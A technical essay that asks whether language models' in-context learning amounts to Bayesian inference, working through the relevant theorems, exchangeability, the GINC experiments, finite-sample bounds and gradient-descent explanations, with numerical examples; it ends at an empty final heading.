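# Is In-Context Learning Bayesian Inference, and What Follows for Steering Language Models by Prompt?

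## What it means to say that a model learns from its prompt as Bayes' rule would

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In-context learning is a change in these predictions caused by the prompt, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The same model can translate, classify or write code depending on its prompt. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model treats its prompt as evidence about which latent concept (an unobserved variable such as a task or topic) produced the text, and weighs that evidence against expectations formed in training, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. If so, it should be possible to calculate how far a given prompt will move a model's behaviour, which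 would help anyone who uses prompts to control one.

### Examples, instructions and system prompts

Suppose a prompt consists of these three lines:

> The plot dragged. → negative
> A joy from start to finish. → positive
> I would watch it again tomorrow. →

A capable model puts most of its probability on "positive", even though the prompt never names the task. Without the first two lines, almost anything could follow the arrow. Each worked example is called a shot, so this is a two-shot prompt, and a "many-shot" prompt has dozens to hundreds. Researchers often use "in-context learning" only for this set-up, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the term more broadly to include, for example, learning an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt.

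An instruction does the same job by describing the task, as in "Label each review as positive or negative." A system prompt is text, usually instructions, that a developer places before the user's words and that applies to the whole conversation. The network processes all of these as tokens in one sequence, but training leads it to treat them differently. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, most of it written by people for other people. Post-training then turns the model into a helpful and safe assistant, and this is largely where it learns to follow instructions, particularly those in system prompts.

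In the Bayesian account, examples are samples of what the concept produces, while an instruction comes closer to naming the concept. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on Xie and colleagues' framework calls a task description an explicit observation of the latent concept. The post also shows that much of the prompt besides the answers can serve as evidence. In experiments on 12 models, researchers replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and performance fell only slightly. Replacing the input sentences with random sentences from a news corpus lowered performance more, by up to 16 percentage points. A Bayesian can explain this by saying that the inputs, the format and the set of possible labels already identify the task. The explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result. If an account can count anything in the prompt as evidence, it needs some independent check on how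 much weight each part should get.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take two hypotheses about where a text came from, a concept C and an alternative A, and call the prompt E. Bayes' rule then reads

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid A)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the odds on the concept before the prompt. The second is the ratio of the likelihoods, the probabilities of the prompt under each hypothesis. Their product is the posterior odds. People in this field call priors and posteriors "beliefs", meaning only probabilities.

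Suppose the prompt is a list of one-line forecasts by a single writer, and the concept is "this writer is a habitual pessimist". One writer in a thousand is a habitual pessimist, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Pessimists write gloomy forecasts 90% of the time and everyone else 30% of the time. A gloomy forecast is therefore three times as likely from a pessimist as from anyone else, so each one multiplies the odds by three.

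| Gloomy forecasts seen | Odds on the concept | Probability of the concept | Probability that the next forecast is gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/999 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 27/999 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 243/999 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 729/999 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 2187/999 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 59049/999 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

It takes seven examples for the concept's probability to pass 50%. The log odds rise in a straight line, starting at −6.9 and increasing by 1.1 (the natural logarithm of three) with each example. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. So a Bayesian predictor's output can barely change over the first few examples, even though each adds as much to the log odds as the seventh.

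The multiplication assumes that the examples are independent once the concept is given, so seven copies of one forecast would be much weaker evidence than seven separate forecasts. Other evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. If a heading such as "Notes of a born pessimist" were 243 times as likely under the concept, it would count as much as five examples, and two gloomy forecasts after it would again bring the odds to 2187/999.

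The last column of the table is the posterior predictive, the forecast of the next item made by averaging each concept's forecast, weighted by the posterior:

$$P(\text{next}\mid E)=\sum_{c}P(\text{next}\mid c,E)\,P(c\mid E)$$

After seven examples, the probability of a gloomy forecast is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.3, or about 0.71. A language model outputs only probabilities of this kind, so nobody can read a posterior over concepts directly from its output. The two can also differ. In the table, a gloomy forecast becomes more likely than not after six examples, while the concept does so after seven.

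### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The order of the forecasts made no difference to that calculation. A sequence whose probability does not depend on the order of its items is exchangeable. In the 1930s the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this property alone is enough to bring in a latent variable. If a sequence is exchangeable at every length, there is some unobserved quantity θ, with a prior π over its values, such that the items are independent draws once θ is given:

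$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A coin example shows why this is surprising. Suppose we predict heads with probability (k+1)/(n+2) after seeing k heads in n tosses. This rule uses only counts, with no hidden bias or prior in the formula. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The rule is exchangeable, so the theorem applies. Its predictions are exactly those of a Bayesian who starts out thinking every possible bias of the coin is equally likely.

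Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, carry this over to models that predict sequences item by item. If such a model is exchangeable, its next-item probabilities are enough to define a prior, a likelihood and a posterior. They call the observation tautological and credit it to de Finetti. They distinguish the words of a sentence, which nobody expects to be exchangeable, from question-and-answer pairs in a prompt, which might be. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) likewise grants that text is not exchangeable at the level of syntax and applies the theorem to a document's topics. Ye and Namkoong point out that the usual architecture does not guarantee exchangeability even for whole examples, because transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) take in each token's position as well as its identity.

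### Three claims of rising strength

"In-context learning is Bayesian inference" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from running them together.

1. The matching claim: the model's predictions are those of some Bayesian predictor.
2. The optimality claim: they are those of the Bayesian predictor that is optimal for the model's training data.
3. The mechanism claim: the model's internal states encode a posterior, the model updates it as the prompt goes on, and its predictions come from it.

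### The matching claim needs a restricted set of concepts

As it stands the matching claim is empty. A model that predicts text item by item gives a probability to the first token, then to the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying these gives a joint probability for any text at all. Each prediction is then a ratio of two joint probabilities, as Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, write it out for the sequences they study:

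$$P(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_{n+1})}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

The model already conditions its own joint distribution on the prompt. We can trivially describe this as Bayesian inference by treating every possible complete text as a "concept" whose prior is the probability the model gives it. The likelihood of a prompt is one if the text begins with that prompt and zero otherwise. Bayes' rule then removes the texts that don't fit and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the posterior predictive exactly equals the model's own prediction. This construction also works for an untrained network with random weights.

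The claim rules something out only if we limit what counts as a concept. The usual limit is that examples are independent draws given the concept. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses de Finetti's theorem to show that a model fits this description if and only if its predictions are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on its order. A predictor that gives the first coin toss even odds, then expects each toss to repeat the previous one with probability 0.9, fails this condition. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.045 and heads, tails, heads 0.005, so no prior over biased coins can reproduce its predictions. For a language model, the corresponding evidence would be predictions that change when someone shuffles the examples, or that violate the martingale property, which follows from exchangeability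 and requires the forecast for the next item to equal the forecast for any later one, given the same data.

A defender of the matching claim can respond by loosening the restriction on which concepts are allowed. The toss-repeating predictor is perfectly Bayesian if "sticky coin" is an allowed concept. This is sometimes legitimate, because real documents do drift and the latest line often matters most. But with every concept added after the fact, fewer possible results would contradict the claim. Fitted curves have the same problem. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) sets out to separate evidence accumulation from the copying of recent tokens, and fits accuracy curves with adjustable terms for the initial odds, the strength of the evidence and its diminishing returns. With that many adjustable terms, a close fit is weak support. The support would be much stronger if parameters estimated on one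 set of prompts predicted behaviour on another.

### The optimality claim fixes the prior

Here the training data supply the prior, so we are not free to choose it. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states that if each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random, the predictor with the lowest average penalty is the posterior predictive over tasks. The paper adds that this theorem concerns the function from prompt to prediction. It does not mean that the network holds a probability distribution over its own weights.

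One test task shows how exact the claim can be. Each sequence reveals a random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols, one pair at a time. After four pairs, 16 outputs are equally likely for a new input, so the optimal forecast has an uncertainty of exactly four bits. If a model trained on such sequences then puts nearly all its probability on one answer, or gives any to an output already used, it does not fit the claim. In a model trained on ordinary text, the corresponding failure would be a prior that does not match how often each kind of document occurs in the data. This is much harder to check, because no one can write down the true distribution of text on the internet.

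The optimality claim covers prompts that resemble the training data, and training may leave the model's behaviour on other prompts undetermined. *Non-identifiable behaviour of meta-learned Bayesian inference*, a research note, illustrates this with two tokens, A and B. Every training sequence comes from a source that produces A either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Suppose the model is then given a sequence from a source that produces A half the time. An exact Bayesian with even prior odds doubles the odds on the two-thirds source at each A and halves them at each B. If A leads by ten, which is unremarkable in a hundred fair draws, the odds reach 1024 to 1 and the Bayesian gives A a probability near two-thirds, when one-half would be better. A trained model might do the same, or it might track the running frequency and do better. Long balanced sequences are so rare in training that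 the two behaviours hardly differ in training loss. A departure from Bayes on such a prompt would therefore not refute the optimality claim, but it would show how little the claim covers. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks*.

Post-training narrows the claim further. Much of it rewards good answers rather than accurate prediction of a body of text, and the theorem does not cover models trained that way. For the assistants people use, it is unclear which data the predictor is supposed to be optimal for.

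### The mechanism claim concerns what happens inside

Matching predictions, even optimal ones, are not enough to determine what a network computes. Under the counting rule above, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a forecast of 0.5. After one more head, the first forecast rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. A system that carries a posterior must therefore distinguish the two cases even while their forecasts are the same.

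Some small transformers do distinguish between belief states that give the same next-token forecast. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a process with 36 possible belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. Distances between the network's internal activations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² of 0.95), and matched distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² of 0.31). If the activations had followed only the forecasts, that would have counted against the mechanism claim.

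Finding a posterior in a model's activations is still not enough to show that the model learns as Bayes' rule would, because the model may not use it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes (2026)* shows this with two toy systems that hold the same posterior about a hidden bit, and update and report it in the same way. One uses the posterior to classify new inputs and gets them all right, while the other ignores it and fails whenever the bit is one. An experimenter has to alter the internal state and check whether behaviour changes accordingly to tell such systems apart.

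*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are Bayesian when they recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer over five rounds. It sets four increasingly strict requirements: the model must act as a Bayesian would, represent the right beliefs, act because of those beliefs, and turn them into choices in the Bayesian way. A version of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, fine-tuned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version trained on the users' true choices. Simple linear read-outs could recover beliefs from both versions, but their accuracy did not predict how close the model's choices came to the ideal ones. Injecting a different prior shifted the recommendations, but no single layer or token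 accounted for the effect. These results are at best partial support for the claim that the model is Bayesian, and they concern a model whose weights had been changed to make it so; before any fine-tuning, the same model performed near chance.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the mechanism claim so far comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave nine open-weight models, from 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a written-out record of 64 coin tosses or a one-line summary of its counts. They then added new tosses and measured how many of those the earlier evidence was worth. For a Bayesian observer of a coin, the answer should be 64 in both cases. It was between 20 and 53 for the record and between 9 and 151 for the summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Discounting the summary as unreliable could explain the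 low figures, but hardly 151. Answers to different questions also did not draw on one shared estimate. When Llama 3.1 8B predicted the next toss, its forecast followed the record closely and almost ignored a stated probability of heads, while its explicit estimate of the coin did the reverse. When the models first wrote out their reasoning, including the counts, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. Li and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and reconstruct the weight of that evidence from whatever text they can re-read.

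## Mathematical arguments that text prediction leads to Bayesian prediction

The optimality claim rests on a theorem with a short proof. Suppose a random process generates each training sequence by picking a task θ from a prior π, and the task then produces a context c (some worked examples), a query x and an answer y. The model receives c and x but never θ. It assigns a probability q(y | x, c) to every possible answer, and its loss is −log q for the answer that occurs. The average loss over all training sequences is the expected cross-entropy.

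Take one particular context and query. Among the training sequences that contain them, the answers follow some distribution p(y | x, c), and the model's average penalty on those sequences is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x,c)\,\log q(y\mid x,c)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy H(p) measures how random the answer is and does not depend on the model. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over answers from p. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best output is p. The same holds for every context and query. Writing p as an average over the tasks that could have produced the context gives

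$$q^*(y\mid x,c)=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid c)\;p(y\mid\theta,x)$$

which is the posterior predictive. This last step assumes that the context bears on the answer only through the task, and that the choice of query reveals nothing about the task. Agarwal and colleagues give the result as their first theorem and describe it as well known.

The earlier example of habitual pessimists shows how this can happen without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the model. Pessimists wrote 1,000 of the million training documents, and other people wrote the other 999,000. About 478 documents from the first group and 218 from the second open with seven gloomy forecasts. Pessimists therefore wrote 69% of the documents with that opening, which matches the posterior that Bayes' rule gave. The eighth forecast is gloomy in about 496 of the documents with that opening, or 71%. A model that learns only how often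 an eighth gloomy forecast follows seven others will therefore output 71%, which is the posterior predictive.

### Earlier statements in meta-learning

The result was familiar in meta-learning, where researchers train a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derived it for networks with memory that predict a sequence one item at a time. They also trained a small LSTM, a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory, on sequences of ten tosses from coins of unknown bias. The best predictor for this problem is the counting rule from the earlier coin example, which uses only the numbers of heads and tails. Heads-tails and tails-heads should therefore leave the memory in the same state. When they plotted the LSTM's memory states in two dimensions, they found a lattice much like the one a table of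 counts would produce.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned the theorem into a method called prior-data fitted networks. A statistician chooses a prior that is easy to sample from and generates many artificial datasets from it. A transformer then learns to predict held-out labels in each dataset from the rest of that dataset. Given a real dataset, the trained network approximates the posterior predictive in a single pass, with no further training. Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They also tested it with the smoothness and scale of the functions unknown, where no exact formula is available. The network still came closer to the true posterior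 predictive than two standard approximations did, and ran more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

So real networks can come very close to the theorem's optimum, but Müller and colleagues had advantages that someone training a language model on text lacks. They knew the prior because they had chosen it, they could generate as much data as they liked, and they left out the position information that would have let the order of examples matter.

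The theorem identifies the best function for infinite data and unlimited capacity. It does not guarantee that a particular network can represent that function or that training will find it. The prior in the theorem is the distribution of tasks that occur in training. If the training data contain only fifty tasks, the optimum is what *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) calls the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only those fifty. A generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution that the fifty came from, would do better on a new task but have a higher expected loss on the training tasks. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain how a model learns a new task from its prompt.

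Few-shot prompts add a further difficulty because they are rare in training. They string together unrelated examples, which ordinary documents seldom do. Errors on rare inputs barely affect the training loss, as the earlier example of long balanced sequences showed.

### Why a prompt can work although it does not look like a document

Xie and colleagues addressed this difficulty with a simplified model of text. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a token from each state. In their set-up, a latent concept is a table of these probabilities. To generate a document, one picks a concept from a prior and runs the corresponding hidden Markov model until the document ends. Because the concept stays the same, a language model has to infer it from the early tokens to predict the later ones well.

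The running example is a concept for short biographies, in which a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. A prompt for the task of naming nationalities might have three lines, "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The transitions within each line are ones a biography would make, but those between lines are not, since a biography of Einstein would go on to physics rather than to Gandhi. The whole prompt is therefore very improbable under the training distribution, even given the right concept. The proof has to show that the evidence for that concept within the lines outweighs the effect of the improbable transitions between them.

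1. Assume that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. Its answer to any prompt is then the posterior predictive, an average over concepts.
2. Compare the weight of each concept θ with that of θ*, the concept that generated the prompt's examples. After n examples, the likelihood ratio between them is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's share shrinks exponentially.
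3. Break the prompt up at the delimiters, the tokens such as line breaks that separate examples. Under the training distribution the examples are not independent, because the hidden state carries over from one line to the next. Xie and colleagues assume that only certain hidden states emit the delimiter, and that no concept makes those states vastly more likely than another does. The likelihood of the prompt then splits into one factor per example, with a bounded error for each.
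4. Add up the evidence and the errors. The concept θ loses out if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

This is the distinguishability condition. The left side is the average evidence against θ from the k tokens of one example. The right side has two penalties for the mismatch with real documents, one for the unusual way each example starts and one for the delimiter. If the condition holds for every wrong concept, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under θ* as the number of examples goes to infinity. Its error rate is then the lowest any predictor could reach.

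Suppose each token carries 0.5 nats of evidence, where a nat is one unit of natural log odds, and the penalties come to 3 nats per example. Five-token examples provide only 2.5 nats each, so the theorem gives no guarantee, however many of them the prompt contains. Ten-token examples provide 5 nats each, which leaves at least 2 after the penalties. Ten such examples favor the prompt's concept by a factor of about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Longer examples help because their inputs, as well as their answers, carry information about the concept. If a wrong concept fails the condition, it must closely resemble the right one. Xie and colleagues show in two further settings that the bound on the extra error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the example length.

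The theorem proves less than "in-context learning is Bayesian inference" might suggest. It concerns only the most probable answer, leaving open whether the probabilities are right, and it requires the prompt's concept to be among those in training. It also assumes that the model reproduces the training distribution exactly, which already makes the model a Bayesian predictor, so it doesn't derive Bayesian behaviour from training. It shows that such a predictor can handle prompts that look unlike the training text.

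### GINC, a synthetic test of the argument

Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial language, the Generative In-Context dataset (GINC), to test whether trained networks behave this way. Each hidden state in GINC combines one of ten entities, such as a person, with one of ten properties, such as nationality, and a shared table gives the token for each combination. Properties change more quickly than entities, as in a biography. Each concept has its own probabilities for moving from one property to another. The training set contained 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens in total, drawn from five equally likely concepts. The prompts had up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

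Both transformers and LSTMs learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. In-context learning failed under three changes to the set-up. Additional examples did not help when the training documents all came from one concept. They also did not help when the model was trained on random transitions between tokens, although this training included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Finally, a model trained normally could not learn from prompts generated by five new concepts. The first two results support the view that in-context learning comes from training on documents with a persistent hidden theme. The third is consistent with the theorem, which covers only concepts from training.

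Other results fit less well with the assumption that a trained model equals the training distribution. On the version with 50 tokens in its vocabulary, these were the results for prompts of 64 ten-token examples:

| Network | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
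| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% |

The LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but did much better on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's structure may suit hidden Markov models. Whatever the reason, networks with nearly equal training performance differed greatly on few-shot prompts, as one would expect if training does little to constrain behaviour on inputs that are rare in the training data.

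Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. GPT-3 is also sensitive to example order. This sensitivity is not by itself a departure from Bayesian prediction, because hidden states carry over between examples in GINC, so the correct prediction can depend on the order of the examples. In some versions of GINC, accuracy was lower with one or a few examples than with none, then recovered as the number of examples grew. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format is distracting at first.

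They tested one prediction on GPT-3 itself, using LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model completes short passages. Accuracy was 70.7% with five long examples, 69.8% with five short ones, 71.4% with ten different short ones, and 69.6% with five short ones repeated twice. If examples count as evidence, repeating them should add little, and here it added nothing. But the differences are small, so they are only weak support.

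Later, *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) used GINC to test a different theory of in-context learning, and Arora and colleagues used it to study behaviour that returns after safety training.

### Finite numbers of examples and imperfect training

Xie and colleagues' theorem requires infinitely many examples and a perfect model. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replaced both with finite requirements. Their training distribution can be any mixture of tasks, not just of hidden Markov models, provided that text on either side of a delimiter is nearly independent, every token always has at least some minimum probability, and no task is too rare. They prove that the likelihood of a wrong task relative to the right one falls exponentially with the number of examples, so the number needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially.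 The proof also works when the labels in the prompt are random, because the inputs are enough to identify the task. This matches the experiments in which random labels hardly lowered accuracy, and Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in their setting is more about recognising a task than learning it.

One of the assumptions they call mild is demanding. It requires the evidence that separates two tasks to exceed 8 log(1/(c₁c₂)) per example, where c₁ is at most one and c₂ is the minimum probability of any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ cannot be larger than 1/50,000, so each example must carry at least 87 nats. A gloomy forecast in the earlier example carried 1.1. Without the disturbance from joining examples together, one example carrying 87 nats would normally be enough to identify its task. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the cases of most interest for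 many-shot prompts, where evidence builds up slowly over dozens of examples. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so learning may still succeed when the condition isn't met.

Another assumption is that the trained model's error is small on every possible string. This assumes away the problem of unusual prompts, since ordinary training makes the error small only on average over the kinds of text in the training data. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to this assumption as unrealistic and work with the average error instead.

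They start from the theorem for a perfectly trained model, under the name of Bayesian model averaging, and bound how much such a model loses by not knowing the task in advance. Its average extra penalty over t examples is at most

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(z^*)}$$

where P(z*) is the prior probability of the true concept. For a concept with a prior of one in a thousand, the total extra penalty never exceeds 6.9 nats, no matter how long the prompt. Averaged over 100 examples, that is 0.07 nats each. Ortega and colleagues had reported the same kind of bound for Bayesian sequence prediction. For a steering prompt, it means that a rare behaviour costs more examples to bring out than a common one, but the cost grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

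For an imperfect model, Zhang and colleagues add the error left over from training, which shrinks with deeper networks and more training tokens. They multiply this error by a factor κ, which must be large enough that no prompt is more than κ times as likely in use as it was in training. Suppose a prompt contains ten joins between examples and each join is 100 times as common in prompts as in training documents. Then κ is at least 10²⁰, and the bound is too loose to be useful for any realistic model. So one can either assume that a model is accurate on unusual prompts, as Wies and colleagues do, or account for their rarity by multiplying the training error by a factor that may be extremely large. Neither approach shows that ordinary training leads to good behaviour on such prompts.

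Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, avoid most of this problem by training the model on prompts. Each training sequence in their set-up is a list of input-output pairs from one of several families of regression tasks, such as linear functions and curves. For squared error, the total risk then splits into two parts:

$$\text{risk}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\text{posterior variance}$$

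The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model M and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and better training or a better architecture can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty the ideal predictor still has after reading the prompt, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce.

For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, they prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as

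$$(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}+\frac{1}{N}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training prompts, p their length, d the number of input features plus one, and α, which is at most one, measures how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the examples. Take α = 1 and suppose that the first term dominates. With a single input feature, halving the bound requires four times as much data. With eight features it takes about 45 times as much. Language has far more than eight dimensions, so the rate says little about how close a language model should be to its ideal.

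Wakayama and Suzuki's result on prompts is more encouraging. If each example favours the true task family over the others by at least some fixed amount on average, the probability that the ideal predictor assigns to wrong families falls exponentially with the number of examples. The remaining error is then about the same as if the predictor had been given the correct family. They tested this on a GPT-2-style transformer, using two task families whose exact posterior they could calculate. The well-trained model followed the ideal predictor closely and, after a few examples, nearly matched a predictor given the correct family.

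They also allow the inputs in the prompt to differ from those in training, as long as the tasks stay the same. The Bayes gap then changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two distributions of prompts.

Prompts can also leave the training distribution by being longer than anything in it. Ortega and colleagues warned that behaviour on such inputs depends on how the network happens to generalise. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a more specific pattern in transformers trained for a statistical estimation problem. Within the training length they stay close to the Bayes-optimal estimator. On longer inputs they behave as if they followed an α-posterior, in which the likelihood enters Bayes' rule raised to a power α:

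$$P_\alpha(\theta\mid E)\propto P(\theta)\,P(E\mid\theta)^\alpha$$

This α is unrelated to Wakayama and Suzuki's. A value below one discounts the evidence. With α = 0.5, each gloomy forecast would add 0.55 to the log odds instead of 1.1, so a prompt would need twice as many examples for the same effect. A model can therefore follow the form of Bayesian updating and still give the evidence the wrong weight.

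### When the right concept is missing

All of these guarantees require that the task behind the prompt is among the tasks in training. If it isn't, an exact Bayesian usually becomes confident in whichever available concept has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if the match is poor. The exact Bayesian in the earlier example considered only sources that produce A two-thirds or one-third of the time. If the true rate is 55%, the forecast settles near 0.67, and more examples won't bring it down.

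The failure on new GINC concepts looks like an example of this, but large models do better. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a test in which GPT-3 learned an arbitrary labelling scheme from its prompt, with sports labelled as animals and vegetables as sports, and performed almost perfectly. This task is very unlikely to have been in the training data. The post suggests that a concept may be a combination of several latent variables, so a model could combine a familiar kind of content with a familiar operation such as swapping labels. That would preserve the Bayesian account, but it would require a set of concepts that nobody has written down.

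A different response is to train the model to expect new priors. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, point out that ordinary training fixes the prior in the weights, so users cannot change it without retraining. They trained a small transformer on sequences containing 20 complete datasets from related tasks, followed by examples of the target task. The opening datasets show what the tasks have in common and so take the place of a prior. When the priors came from the range seen in training, the model's forecasts in linear regression almost matched those of a full Bayesian calculation from the same data. With priors outside that range and few examples of the target task, the model did better than this calculation, whose assumptions about the range were now wrong. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the network extrapolates to new priors. So a prompt can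 reset a model's prior, at least if training has prepared the model for it, but these results leave open whether training on ordinary text does so.

### Gradient descent as a rival explanation

A second line of theory describes in-context learning as optimisation inside the network. In 2022 von Oswald and colleagues, and separately Akyürek and colleagues, showed that a transformer's layers can carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent, the usual method for training a network's weights, calculates how the error would change with each parameter, then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it. Here the parameters belong to a small temporary model that exists only in the activations, and the network's own weights stay fixed.

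Linear regression shows how this works. The temporary model predicts y as w·x, starts from w = 0, and has the squared error ½Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² on the examples. One step of size η gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, so the forecast for a new input x is

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, has the same form. It compares a query from the current token with keys from other tokens, then adds up those tokens' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. With x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the ηyᵢ as values, a single attention layer that omits the usual normalisation of the weights performs the step, and further layers can perform more steps.

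The link with Bayes is ridge regression, a standard method that adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error. Suppose the true w comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the answers contain normal noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

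Multiplied by 2σ², this is the ridge objective with penalty λ = σ²/τ². The w that minimises it is the peak of the posterior. Since the posterior is a normal distribution, its peak is also its mean:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of X are the inputs. Gradient descent on the ridge objective therefore converges to the Bayesian answer. Take two examples with a single input feature, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 3), and set both variances to one. The posterior mean is 8/6, or 1.33. With steps of size 0.1, the estimates of w develop as follows:

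| Step | Gradient descent on squared error | Gradient descent with ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Limit | 1.60 | 1.33 |

Even without the penalty, gradient descent passes close to the Bayesian answer between its second and third steps. An experimenter who measured only a shallow network's predictions could easily attribute them to either gradient descent or Bayesian inference.

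*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) extends the construction from a single best guess to the whole forecast distribution. For Gaussian processes, the mean and variance of the forecast are solutions of the same type of equation. Attention layers can solve both equations at once by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections. The corrections for the mean start from the labels, and those for the variance start from the similarities between the query and the examples. A small final network then turns the mean and variance into probabilities. The error in the mean and variance falls exponentially with the number of layers. The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts are compatible in this case, because gradient descent is a way to compute the function that Bayes' rule defines.

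A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find quite different ones. Wies and colleagues object that the gradient-descent papers do not explain why training on natural text should lead to weights that implement gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues raise the same doubt about the match with pretrained models. Kang and colleagues cite proofs that partly answer the objection for a very simple case. When a single-layer transformer trains on linear regression, the best possible weights carry out one step of a form of gradient descent. No comparable proof exists for a deep model trained on text.

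### Observations that would separate the two accounts

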